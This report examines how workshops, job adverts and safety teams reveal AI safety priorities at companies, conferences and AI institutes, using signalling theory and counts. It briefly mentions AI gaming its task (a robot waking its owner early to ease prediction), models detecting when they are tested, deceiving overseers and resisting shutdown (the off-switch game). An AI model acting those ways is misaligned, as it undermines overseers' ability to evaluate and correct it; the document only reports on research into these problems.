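# Workshops, job adverts and safety teams as evidence of AI safety priorities

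## What can a workshop, a job advert or a new team say about an institution's priorities?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, and it covers dangers as different as biological weapons and bad medical advice. No institution works on all of them equally. Outsiders cannot directly observe which dangers a company, a conference or a government body takes seriously, so they rely on indicators, which are observable things treated as evidence of its priorities. Papers and forum posts are the easiest indicators to collect. Conference workshops, job adverts and safety teams are fewer and harder to count, but somebody had to commit a room, a salary or a group of staff to each of them.

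A team that works on the danger of humans losing control of AI systems requires years of salaries, while a forum post about the same danger can be written in an afternoon. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a job advert from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists pay of $350,000 a year. At that rate, five people cost $5.25 million over three years, not counting shares and computing power, while an afternoon of one such person's time costs about $670. The company also gives up the product work those five people could have done, which may be the larger loss if it is short of engineers.

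Attention is how much an institution or community notices and discusses a risk. Commitment is the scarce resources it assigns to that risk, such as staff, money, computing power or places on a programme. There can be more of one than the other. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he would grant outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate the safety of the company's AI, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot programme appears much more restrictive. Altman's promise is evidence of attention, while the terms of the pilot are better evidence of commitment. An institution can also commit more to a risk than public discussion suggests. The UK government requires high-level security vetting for the posts in *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio*, a call for staff to work on chemical and biological risks,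 and people with that clearance probably publish less than academics on the same subject.

The main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, large annual meetings where researchers present peer-reviewed papers. Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. AI institutes are government bodies that test or oversee advanced AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST and the EU AI Office.

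### Ordering the traces by cost

Political scientists have already ranked institutions by how hard it is for people to reach a collective decision in them. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) did this in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, using 15 data sets, most of them on American politics. News coverage and congressional hearings come early in the policy process, and laws and budgets come late. The paper opens with Social Security, the US pension system. Members of Congress introduced 54 bills on it in 1941 alone, yet between 1939 and 1950 Congress enacted only two very minor adjustments before raising benefits by 77% at once. A count of bills would therefore have shown far more activity in that decade than a count of laws. The lag between wide discussion of the problem and the commitment of resources to it was about ten years.

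A similar ordering for AI safety runs from a post to a budget line.

| Trace | Who decides | What it costs | How to reverse it | What else could have produced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post | One author | An afternoon | Delete it | A news event, a wish for readers |
| Paper | Its authors, then reviewers | Weeks or months of research, sometimes a lot of computing power | Move to another subject | A student's need to publish, a handy dataset |
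| Workshop | Outside organisers propose, conference chairs choose | Months of organising, one room for a day | Do not propose it again | Energetic organisers, a sponsor, fashion |
| Job advert | A hiring manager, usually with approval for the salary | Hours of writing and recruiters' time | Take it down | A departure, a search for talent with no vacancy behind it |
| Hire | A manager and a candidate | A salary, often for years | Dismissal, or waiting for the person to leave | A strong candidate who brought the subject along |
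| Team | Senior executives | Several salaries, computing power, other projects | Reorganise | Regulation, publicity, a tidier organisation chart |
| Budget line | Top management or a legislature | Money that other departments wanted | Wait for the next budget | A legal duty, last year's budget |

The order is rough. A paper built on large training runs can cost far more than a workshop. A job advert costs less to write than either, and it ranks above them only because it points to a salary that someone has probably approved. Traces can also appear out of sequence. Anthropic's job advert *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026) describes Safeguards Labs as a new team, so an outsider could learn about the team from the advert.

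What a workshop shows about an institution's priorities also depends on who provides the resources. According to *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026), NeurIPS gives each accepted workshop one room, a basic set of microphones and five conference registrations. It doesn't pay for anyone's travel, and organisers or their sponsors buy anything extra. Outside organisers compete for the slots with proposals of at most five pages, according to the same chairs' *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*. A workshop on AI deception therefore commits several people's spare time and one of the conference's scarce rooms. If one of the organisers works at a frontier company, the company has committed very little.

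A team is easier to disband than the money spent on it suggests. An executive can dissolve one in a day and reassign all its members, and outsiders may not be able to tell. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI replied that the team remains. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute.

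### When a cost reveals something

A costly trace is informative only if it costs more for those who lack the quality it is taken to show. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) illustrates this with an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and the others are worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones, who find it easier, only *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will get no education if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and the more productive ones will get *y*\* if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold whenever *y*\* is between 1 and 2. Education then sorts the applicants perfectly, even though it makes nobody more productive in this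 example.

We can replace the applicants with institutions. Suppose half of AI companies are committed, meaning they want research on loss of control for its own sake, and the other half are indifferent and want only the reputation. Recruits, regulators and customers cannot tell them apart. A company gains 10 units if these outsiders are sure it is committed, 5 if they think the odds are even, and nothing if they are sure it is indifferent. A safety team costs 12 units in salaries and displaced work, but a committed company gets back 6 in research it wanted anyway. The numbers are invented, and each row is a separate case.

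| Trace | Net cost to a committed company | Net cost to an indifferent company | Who produces it | Chance that a company with this trace is committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 0.1 | 0.1 | Both | 50% |
| Sponsoring a workshop | 1 | 2 | Both | 50% |
| Team | 6 | 12 | Committed companies only | 100% |

Outsiders learn nothing from the post, since any company can afford it. They learn nothing from sponsorship either, because although it costs the indifferent company twice as much as the other, both companies spend well below the reward of 5. Spence made the same point about education, that a difference in cost is necessary for a signal to work but not sufficient. Only the team separates the two types, because it costs the indifferent company more than the reward of 10 and the other company less.

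The result fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose the team also catches fraud and helps retain paying customers, which returns 5 units to an indifferent company. The team's net cost to that company drops to 7, and some indifferent companies will now form one too. A team that protects users from abuse of a popular product is therefore probably weaker evidence of a company's concern for safety than a team working on loss of control, since few customers pay for that work. Spence noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some types of job and not for others, and a safety team similarly seems to be a signal for some risks and not for others.

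People and institutions can send signals without intending to. Spence's students may study without any thought of impressing employers, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that applied costly signalling to AI in 2023, also warned that not all signals are intentional. This is a large part of why job adverts are useful evidence. When the UK AI Security Institute recruited for a new team in early 2026, it told applicants that risk models for AI agents, including loss of control, were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. In explaining the job to applicants, it also showed outsiders where it saw a gap.

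The timing of a cost also matters. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, distinguishes between costs the sender has already paid and can't recover, and costs the sender pays only if it backs out. The work behind a finished workshop is the first kind of cost, and a public pledge carries the second. CSET adds instalment costs, which the sender keeps paying over time. Salaries fit this last type best, so a team is good evidence of a company's priorities while the company keeps paying it, but poor evidence of what they will be a year later.

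Writing has lost some of its value as a signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, an application tailored one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that after an AI writing tool arrived on a large platform, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Freelance coding is different from AI safety, and a paper with experiments still takes more than prose. But a long, polished post about a risk is weaker evidence of effort than it was in 2021. Employers responded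 to the same problem by looking at what people had done, which is the argument for counting hires and teams.

### How a worry reaches the people who decide

In Spence's model, each sender is a single mind that weighs costs against rewards. A company contains many people with different worries, and in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) asked how any of those worries leads to action. He argued that decision-makers act on the few issues they are focusing on at the time, and that their focus depends on their situation, such as a particular meeting, report or deadline. The organisation's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues and which people get into the meeting. Ocasio called the meetings, reports and procedures "channels".

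A researcher at a frontier company who comes to believe that its models could deceive the people overseeing them can publish her concerns that evening. To get staff for the problem, she needs to get it onto the agenda of a meeting with someone who controls hiring. She also needs to propose a response, since decision-makers in Ocasio's model attend to answers as well as issues. He also expected them to favour answers that use resources the organisation already has. A company with an established cybersecurity group will therefore find it easier to add another cybersecurity job than to create its first job on deception, even if its executives worry about both equally.

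On this view, a team is an odd indicator because it both results from past attention and causes later attention. Its head has a duty to keep raising one kind of issue and may sit in the meeting that approves new models. The absence of a team is weak evidence of indifference, since staff can discuss a risk for years without finding a channel through which to raise it. Announcements also need careful reading, because a newly announced team may have only one member. Ocasio pointed out that an executive committee may adopt a plan that nobody then implements, as implementation takes many further decisions.

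Ocasio defines attention broadly, to include the time and effort that decision-makers spend. Separating commitment from attention shows the researcher's problem, which is that her colleagues can talk about deception every day while nobody is paid to work on it. Later research also makes the channels look less fixed. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024) describes a case study of the telecoms company Ericsson, where channels changed from below as well as from the top after a restructuring. The paper puts more weight on the quality of attention, including how stable its focus is, than on a fixed quantity of it. A headcount doesn't measure that quality, and five people who stay on one problem for four years may represent more attention than ten who change subject every quarter.

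### Counting, and what to count

Job adverts show whom an institution is trying to hire, but not how many people already work there. A team of ten that loses four members and advertises three posts is shrinking, although its adverts suggest growth. The number of adverts also doesn't necessarily match the number of hires. Anthropic first published its *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025) in October 2025 and was still updating it in August 2026, which could mean a single post that is hard to fill or a steady intake of several people. The British call for chemical and biological specialists invites expressions of interest at a range of seniority levels, so it need not correspond to any particular vacancy.

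Counts also need to be compared with a total. A listings site that carried Anthropic's alignment advert in June 2026 showed 400 open roles at the company. If 20 of those concerned safety, and a year later 30 out of 1,000 did, the number of safety adverts would have risen by half but their share would have fallen from 5% to 3%. The same applies to conferences. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops, so one more on safety would raise the share by about one percentage point.

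"Safety" is too wide a category for most of these counts. A company that hires twenty people to keep children away from harmful chatbot conversations, and nobody to study loss of control, has made a choice that a single total would hide. The remedy is to sort the traces by threat model, a specific account of how AI could cause harm. Five cover most of the ground:

- Weapons: AI helps someone to make or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.
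- Cyberattack: AI finds or exploits weaknesses in computer systems, or helps a person to do so.
- Loss of control: people can no longer oversee, correct or shut down an AI system.
- Manipulation: AI deceives or persuades people on a large scale, for instance in fraud or elections.
- Harm to users: people come to harm through their own use of a product, as when a chatbot encourages self-harm.

Governments already divide the subject in roughly this way. The mission statement in the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* advert covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, chemical and biological threats, large-scale societal disruption and loss of control. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a US government group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a risk report on cybersecurity, biosecurity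 and control of models, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. The fit is imperfect because "societal disruption" could include manipulation, unemployment or both, and alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, is relevant to several threat models at once. When an advert or workshop names no threat model, recording it as unassigned is safer than guessing from the title.

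## What does a conference's workshop programme measure?

The chairs of the three main machine-learning conferences reject most workshops that outside researchers propose, so the number of safety workshops reflects the chairs' choices as well as the researchers'.

### How the chairs choose

NeurIPS received 454 valid workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting and accepted 102, or 22%. The six chairs invited 1,021 reviewers, of whom 353 agreed to help, and at least two read each proposal. Reviewers judged the organisers, the speakers, the diversity of the team and the logistics as well as the importance and novelty of the subject. A proposal on biological misuse with no confirmed speakers could therefore lose to one on power grids with a full list. Zamzmi and colleagues had told proposers that they would not simply add up the scores, and the chairs also sought a balance among research areas, applications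 and theory. They reported that some areas were more competitive than others but did not name them. NeurIPS split its workshops between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and the acceptance rate was 21.5% for Sydney and 25.4% for Paris because the numbers of proposals and rooms differed.

Two chairs, Neu and Paquette, chose ICML's 44 workshops from 247 proposals without outside reviewers, as they explain in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*. One of them read each proposal and removed any with a shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule or organisers without clear roles. About 70 were left, and the chairs were confident that all of them would have made great workshops. They grouped these by topic, read them all again and settled the list over several video calls. They admit that some of the final decisions reflected "our personal taste as scientists".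 When an established group and a new one proposed the same topic, they decided case by case which to accept. They rejected about 26 good proposals at this stage, and an outsider cannot tell how many of those concerned safety.

ICLR 2026 received 151 workshop proposals, up from 122 the year before, and found 135 of them valid. It accepted 40 because the venue in Rio de Janeiro had 40 rooms. The chairs tried to prevent the same topics, speakers and organisers from recurring across workshops. *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, by Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, had stated in advance that if several strong proposals covered similar topics, the chairs would accept only one. NeurIPS allowed for one or two in such cases.

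NeurIPS and ICLR both limit one possible source of bias by forbidding chairs and reviewers to influence decisions about workshops whose organisers work for the same organisation as they do, anywhere in the world. For example, one of ICLR's four chairs worked at Google DeepMind, so the rule barred him from influencing decisions about workshops his colleagues proposed.

### When interest in a subject surges

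At least 60 of ICML's 247 proposals (24%) had some form of "agentic AI" in the title. The phrase refers to AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Many of these proposals had overlapping aims and even some of the same invited speakers, and Neu and Paquette accepted only a handful to leave space for other topics. In the published list, three titles contain the word "agentic" and another five contain "agents". Agents therefore made up 24% of the proposals but 7% of the programme, or 18% if the titles with "agents" are included. Even with those included, at most 13% of the proposals about agents were accepted, compared with about 19% of the others.

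The same could happen to safety without anyone being hostile to the subject. An imaginary conference has 50 rooms, receives 250 proposals every year and accepts one workshop per topic.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals | 10 | 20 |
| Distinct topics among them | 4 | 4 |
| Safety workshops accepted | 4 | 4 |
| Safety's share of proposals | 4% | 8% |
| Safety's share of the programme | 8% | 8% |

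Twenty groups proposed a safety workshop in the second year, up from ten, but the programme still listed four. Only the chairs know that the acceptance rate for safety fell from 40% to 20%. If the ten extra proposals had covered two new topics, such as deception by AI agents and the theft of models, the count could have risen to six. The number of accepted workshops is closer to a count of the safety topics that the chairs consider distinct than to a measure of how many people care about safety.

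Small subjects benefit from the same rule. Suppose the imaginary conference receives two proposals on wireless networks and accepts one. The subject's share rises from 0.8% of the proposals to 2% of the programme. ICML accepted a workshop on wireless networks in 2026, though its chairs don't report how many people proposed one.

Proposals would be a better measure of what researchers want to discuss, since no venue limits their number. The three conferences' 2026 announcements give totals but don't list the rejected proposals, and the only figure for a single topic is ICML's for agentic AI. Araujo and colleagues link to the previous year's successful proposals on OpenReview, the website where organisers submit them, but not to the rejected ones. ICML's chairs had already grouped their shortlist by topic, so a table of proposals and acceptances for each topic would probably have taken little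 extra work.

A count of proposals would have faults too. A proposal for ICML is two pages long, and language models have made it easy to produce a polished one. Similar proposals may come from overlapping groups of friends. The count would also have to be compared with the total. ICML received only about 150 proposals in 2025, so safety proposals would have had to grow by more than 65% in 2026 to gain any share. Proposals are also evidence of researchers' attention rather than of what the conference itself will commit rooms to. Judging the conference's priorities would require counts of both proposals and accepted workshops, because a low acceptance rate for good safety proposals would be stronger evidence than either count alone.

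### How many safety workshops were there in 2026?

The answer depends mostly on the definition. A narrow one counts a title only if it uses the word "safety", "security", "alignment" or "governance" about AI systems or the people they affect. Four NeurIPS workshops pass:

- *The Third Workshop on Agents in the Wild: Safety, Security, and Beyond*
- *Foundations of Language Model Security*
- *Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems*
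- *Workshop on Child Safety in AI*

Four workshops also pass at ICML: the second *Agents in the Wild*, *Technical AI Governance Research*, the *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* and a workshop on compositional learning that has "Safety" in its subtitle.

A broad definition also includes workshops with titles about privacy, how AI systems fail, and whether people can trust, interpret or verify AI systems in general. This adds eight workshops at NeurIPS, including *Interpretability as a Science*, *Who Verifies the Agents?* and two on privacy. It adds five at ICML, including *Failure Modes in Agentic AI* and *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a field that tries to work out what happens inside a model.

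The titles of several workshops leave it unclear whether they are about safety. At NeurIPS, these are the workshops on secure quantum machine learning, "aligned" long-term memory, tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, and agents that manage other agents, as well as two on using interpretability to make scientific discoveries. At ICML, they are the workshops on trustworthy video generation, uncertainty in agentic systems and "unknown unknowns".

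| Definition | NeurIPS (102 workshops) | ICML (44 workshops) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 4 (4%) | 4 (9%) |
| Broad | 12 (12%) | 9 (20%) |
| Broad, with borderline titles | 18 (18%) | 12 (27%) |

The choice of definition changes the NeurIPS count by a factor of more than four, far more than the count is likely to change from one year to the next. A trend is therefore worth reporting only if the same person has applied the same written rule to every year. ICML has the higher share on all three definitions, but the numbers are so small that retitling one workshop would move its share by more than two percentage points. *Agents in the Wild* and *Trustworthy AI for Good* appear in both lists.

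Searching for keywords alone would add errors. In 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop on "representational alignment", which concerns how similarly artificial and biological neural systems represent the world. Its organisers counted 688 ICLR submissions on the subject that year, up from 443 in 2025. An automatic search for "alignment" could count all of that growth as growth in safety research.

### What the titles hide

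Only one title in the two lists, *Child Safety in AI*, points to a threat model. It belongs under harm to users, though it doesn't specify the kind of harm. No title mentions weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or manipulation. *Foundations of Language Model Security* comes close to cyberattacks, but it refers to the security of the models, whereas the threat model concerns what people or AI systems could do to other computers. At least eight NeurIPS titles mention biology, medicine or drugs, but none mentions misuse.

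Organisers have a practical reason to leave "safety" out of their workshop titles. In its call for proposals, ICML warned that "AI Safety" may interest many people but is unlikely to distinguish one proposal from the rest. It suggested something more specific, like "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts". That subject matters for safety, because a model that is overconfident on inputs unlike its training data can fail badly, but a count of titles containing "safety" would not include it. If more people propose safety workshops, each has a stronger reason to avoid the word, so the count could fall while interest rises.

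ICML also told proposers that the first or second edition of a workshop has a better chance of acceptance than a long-running one. A safety series at ICML may therefore have to end or change its name after a few years, even if attendance is growing. Under NeurIPS and ICLR policy, belonging to a series neither helps nor hurts a proposal.

Abstracts reveal more than titles, and reading them can raise or lower a count based on titles alone. One abstract in ICLR's 2026 programme lists the safety of language-model agents sixth among its topics, with subtopics that include intervention and control, which are close to loss of control. A workshop on "lifelong agents", also at ICLR, includes long-term alignment with human values among its subjects. The same programme has a workshop on AI with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Many arguments about loss of control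 start from that possibility, but the title doesn't show whether the organisers want to bring it about or prevent it.

Other workshops sound closer to catastrophic risk than they are. In 2025 NeurIPS held one on socially responsible and trustworthy foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Its abstract lists bias, misinformation, privacy violations and environmental concerns. Another, on "safe-assured" robotic systems, dealt with self-driving cars and robot arms that behave unpredictably and cause accidents. Both topics can reasonably be called safety, so a broad count would include them, but neither abstract would support a claim about weapons or loss of control. Reading all 146 abstracts from NeurIPS and ICML in 2026 at five minutes each would take only about twelve hours and give a far better indicator.

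### Safety workshops since 2019

ICLR held no workshops on separate topics before 2019, so the lack of a safety workshop there in 2018 is not evidence of its priorities. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, describes how she and her co-organisers used one of the first, Safe ML, to try to bring together researchers on present-day and long-term safety. About 100 people came, and five of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment. One of the five showed that a learning system can have an incentive to change its task instead of solving it. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early to make the prediction easier.

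Fourteen of the other papers were on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. The organisers hadn't planned this emphasis, but half of the submissions on near-term safety were on adversarial examples, and the accepted papers reflected that. Roughly six in seven Safe ML papers were not about loss of control, so it would be a mistake to count the whole workshop as attention to that problem.

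The 2022 NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop was more direct about existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. Its organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise them. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI and engaged with the existing arguments.

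If 100 papers had competed for that second $50,000, each could have expected $500 on average for what may have been a day's writing. Some authors would have discussed existential risk anyway, while others may have added a few paragraphs for the money, and a reader could not easily tell them apart. In Spence's model, the prize lowered the net cost of the signal for everyone, perhaps below zero. The prize may still have changed minds, since authors must read the arguments to answer them. But a rise in such papers in 2022 would have been mainly evidence of a funder's priorities, and evidence of researchers' priorities only if it continued after the prizes stopped.

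A repeated workshop series is better evidence of lasting interest. *Agents in the Wild* reached its third edition at NeurIPS in 2026, so chairs have repeatedly chosen it over other proposals, and people have volunteered to run it each time. It is weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than the 2022 workshop, because "safety, security, and beyond" could cover anything from leaked passwords to an agent that resists shutdown.

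Workshop lists don't capture all of the interest in safety. Rishub Tamirisa and Bhrugu Bharathi organised a ninety-minute social for safety researchers at ICLR in 2025, with a half-hour panel, conversation and refreshments. They report in *ML Safety Social* that similar events at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024 drew between 150 and 300 people. That is more than Safe ML drew in a whole day in 2019, although the conferences themselves have also grown. The socials are evidence that the people who came were interested in safety, but almost no evidence of the conferences' commitment to it, because hosting such a short event takes little time or money.

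### Meetings that choose their own guests

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, avoids the competition for rooms by holding its own invitation-only Alignment Workshops. It often schedules them next to a big conference so that people can attend both. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* describes a two-day workshop in December 2025, immediately before NeurIPS. The Seoul workshop was on 6 July 2026, the day before ICML's main sessions began. Earlier workshops were in Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London.

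The San Diego talks were much more specific than any conference's workshop titles. One covered tests of whether AI can help with dangerous biology, another covered AI in cybersecurity, and a third covered how well AI systems can influence people. A talk on AI control, which means keeping a model from causing harm even if it tries to, dealt with loss of control. In another, the speaker warned that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The talks touched on four of the five threat models, while the 146 workshop titles from NeurIPS and ICML in 2026 pointed to one. This is partly because a talk lasts perhaps half an hour and a workshop all day, and people give shorter events narrower titles. The San Diego organisers also had no reason to make their subject sound new to a selection committee.

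These meetings are hard to interpret as evidence about institutions. FAR.AI can hold another one whenever it has the money and the guests, without displacing a workshop on climate or chip design, so the series shows what FAR.AI and its funders want but little about the conferences nearby. The committee for San Diego included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and speakers came from both companies and from Google DeepMind. This shows that the companies let senior staff spend a day or two on the subject, which is a small commitment. Outsiders also see only part of what happens. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything at that meeting was off the record unless a participant or speaker chose otherwise. Researchers may speak more frankly under such a rule, so the published talks may be the least frank part of the meeting.

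### A track of its own at AAAI

A talk given in San Diego about detecting how well a model's internal workings match human values appeared a month later as a paper in the alignment track at AAAI. AAAI is the large general AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. A track has its own chairs, call for papers and reviewing criteria. AAAI publishes its papers in the conference proceedings, while NeurIPS leaves workshop papers out of its proceedings, so a track is more useful to researchers who need publications for their careers. A track also doesn't have to compete with other subjects for a room every year.

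AAAI's special track on AI alignment began in 2023 or 2025, depending on whether one goes by its subject or its name. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* introduced a new track for the 2023 conference, on AI systems that fail in the face of uncertainty. The 2024 call was titled *Call for the Special Track on Safe, Robust and Responsible AI*. The present name came with the 2025 conference, for which submissions opened on 8 July 2024. AAAI's *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* still mentioned the old track in a rule about how many papers an author may submit, which suggests that the organisers had adapted an older text. Dating AAAI's commitment from the current name would put it two years late, but dating it from 2023 would miss a real change, because the 2025 call covered the question of how people could control systems that surpass human intelligence.

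AAAI (2025) lists 66 accepted papers in its first volume on alignment, and AAAI (2026) lists 106 in the second, an increase of 61%. Over the same period, submissions to the whole conference rose 99%, from 15,532 to 30,948, according to the opening slides of AAAI (2026). The comparison is rough because it sets accepted papers against submitted ones. But the alignment track seems to have grown more slowly than the conference, which the number of accepted papers alone doesn't show.

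AAAI doesn't appear to have published the number of submissions to the alignment track. Nearly 29,000 of the conference's 30,948 submissions went to the main track, according to the introduction to the proceedings of AAAI (2026). That leaves about 2,000 for everything else, including a track on AI for social impact. Alignment paper numbers go up to at least 696 in AAAI's schedule *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025). If AAAI numbered the papers in sequence, the track received between 700 and 2,000 submissions and accepted between 5% and 15% of them. The main track accepted about 17.5%, so the alignment track was probably no easier to get into. Some of the 700 may have been abstracts that never became papers, in which case the acceptance rate would be higher.

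The label covers a wide range of papers. The 2025 volume contains a paper on the off-switch game, a mathematical model of whether an AI system would let a person turn it off, and the 2026 volume has one on how confirmation bias affects people who oversee AI. The 2026 volume also has papers on diagnosing skin cancer, predicting share prices and grading models on Chinese essays. The count includes these papers but misses alignment papers submitted to the main track, because AAAI doesn't transfer papers between tracks.

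The calls show a change in what the organisers consider important. AAAI (2025) kept the same eight topics for the 2026 conference, including one called "Superintelligence". In its call for the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) replaced that topic with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, and asked what happens to measurement when systems recognise a test. The list of keywords also grew from 12 to 22. The new ones include "AI Control and Monitoring" and "Manipulation and Sycophancy", so two of the five threat models now have their own keywords, while weapons and cyberattack have none.

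Rewriting a call takes a few people a few days, so the new list is evidence of the chairs' attention more than of AAAI's commitment. The number of papers under each keyword would be more informative, because it would show which dangers researchers were working on without anyone having to guess from titles. AAAI presumably has those numbers, since authors normally choose keywords when they submit.

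## What can be read from job adverts, and how should they be counted?

Job titles can identify a threat model directly, which only one of the 146 workshop titles at NeurIPS and ICML did. Workshop organisers have a reason to keep the word "safety" out of their titles, but an employer who needs an expert on nuclear weapons has to ask for one. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people who would stop others from misusing its models, according to Axios' *Help wanted*. The jobs covered chemicals and explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams, cybercrime and other harms. A spokesperson said the company names the exact harm in the titles to recruit the right candidates.

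These jobs paid in the mid to upper $200,000s. At $270,000 each, 32 people would cost about $8.6 million a year, not counting shares or computing power. All the openings concerned misuse by people, so they don't show how many staff Anthropic wanted for work on loss of control. Anthropic told Axios that it employs hundreds of people dedicated to safety, so the 32 would either add to a much larger group or replace people who had left it.

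### What the text of an advert adds

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) was probably one of the 32. The analyst will review accounts flagged for possible cyberattacks or malware, decide what to do about them, and tell engineers about the detection models' mistakes and the policy team about gaps in the rules. Applicants need experience of reviewing content or investigating abuse "at volume". The advert is good evidence that Anthropic expects a steady flow of attempted misuse and will pay somebody to deal with it, but not of research into what future models could do to computer networks, which the title alone would also fit. Anthropic warns that the job may later expand to other areas of enforcement, so the focus on cyberattacks is provisional.

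Other adverts are for research on dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* is for the Dangerous Asymmetric Harms team, which develops safety systems and policies for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Sorting adverts only by threat model would group this job with an enforcement job on nuclear harms. Also recording the type of work (research, engineering, enforcement or policy) takes little extra time and distinguishes a company that studies a danger from one that mainly handles reports of it.

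Pay is harder to interpret. It shows what a company is willing to spend on a post, but differences in pay may only reflect the market for a skill. The cyber analyst will earn between $285,000 and $330,000, while the equivalent job on radiological and nuclear harms, reposted on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, pays between $245,000 and $285,000. Banks, software companies and governments all compete for cybersecurity experts, and far fewer employers need people who understand radiological weapons, so the gap is weak evidence that Anthropic worries more about cyberattacks than about nuclear weapons.

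Seniority and reporting lines help show how much influence a job will have. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus shares, and Rogelberg (2025) reported that Sam Altman mentioned cybersecurity and users' mental health among the concerns. The post was in OpenAI's Safety Systems organisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and involved setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needed more safeguards. The work would feed directly into decisions about releasing models. In Ocasio's terms, the person hired would have a channel to the people who decide, which an analyst reviewing flagged accounts probably wouldn't. A simple count gives the adverts for these two jobs the same weight. Neither advert can show how long an arrangement will last, and the disputed report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team came only eight months later.

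Some adverts fit no single threat model. OpenAI's *Data Scientist, Safety* describes safety teams that work on misuse, misalignment, fraud, abuse and the protection of vulnerable users. That covers most of the five threat models, so the advert belongs under "unassigned". Other adverts mention safety repeatedly but are for a different kind of work. Marketing Brew found several OpenAI adverts in 2026 for people to explain the company's safety efforts to the public, including an advert for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" that has since disappeared. A keyword search would count that role as a safety job.

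The same problem affects much larger counts. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched AI-related adverts in 22 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". The share with at least one of them rose from nearly zero in 2019 to 0.9% in 2025. In the United States it was 3.5% for legal jobs but only about 1% for AI-related jobs as a whole. Countries with stronger AI legislation didn't have higher shares, and the researchers suggested that companies' reputations might matter more than regulation. Any employer can easily add a phrase to an advert, so in Spence's model the phrase is much weaker evidence of the employer's priorities than a salary for someone who works full time on the risk from biological weapons.

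Anthropic's public job feed also gives each advert's requisition number and time of first publication, which applicants rarely see. The cyber advert, number 266166, appeared on 10 July 2026. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026), number 266165, had appeared three minutes earlier, and Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026), number 266168, followed about half an hour later. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) appeared on 13 July. This looks like one round of planning, so the four adverts are better evidence of a single decision to expand enforcement than of separate judgements about four risks.

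Update dates are less useful. All four adverts show updates within about a second of each other on 21 August 2026, so somebody probably changed them in bulk. A recent update therefore doesn't prove that a manager still wants to fill the job. The Safeguards engineering advert Anthropic first published in October 2025 may have got its August 2026 date the same way.

### What else the companies were recruiting for

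*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, classified the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related jobs had grown from 17% to 31% of open roles at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

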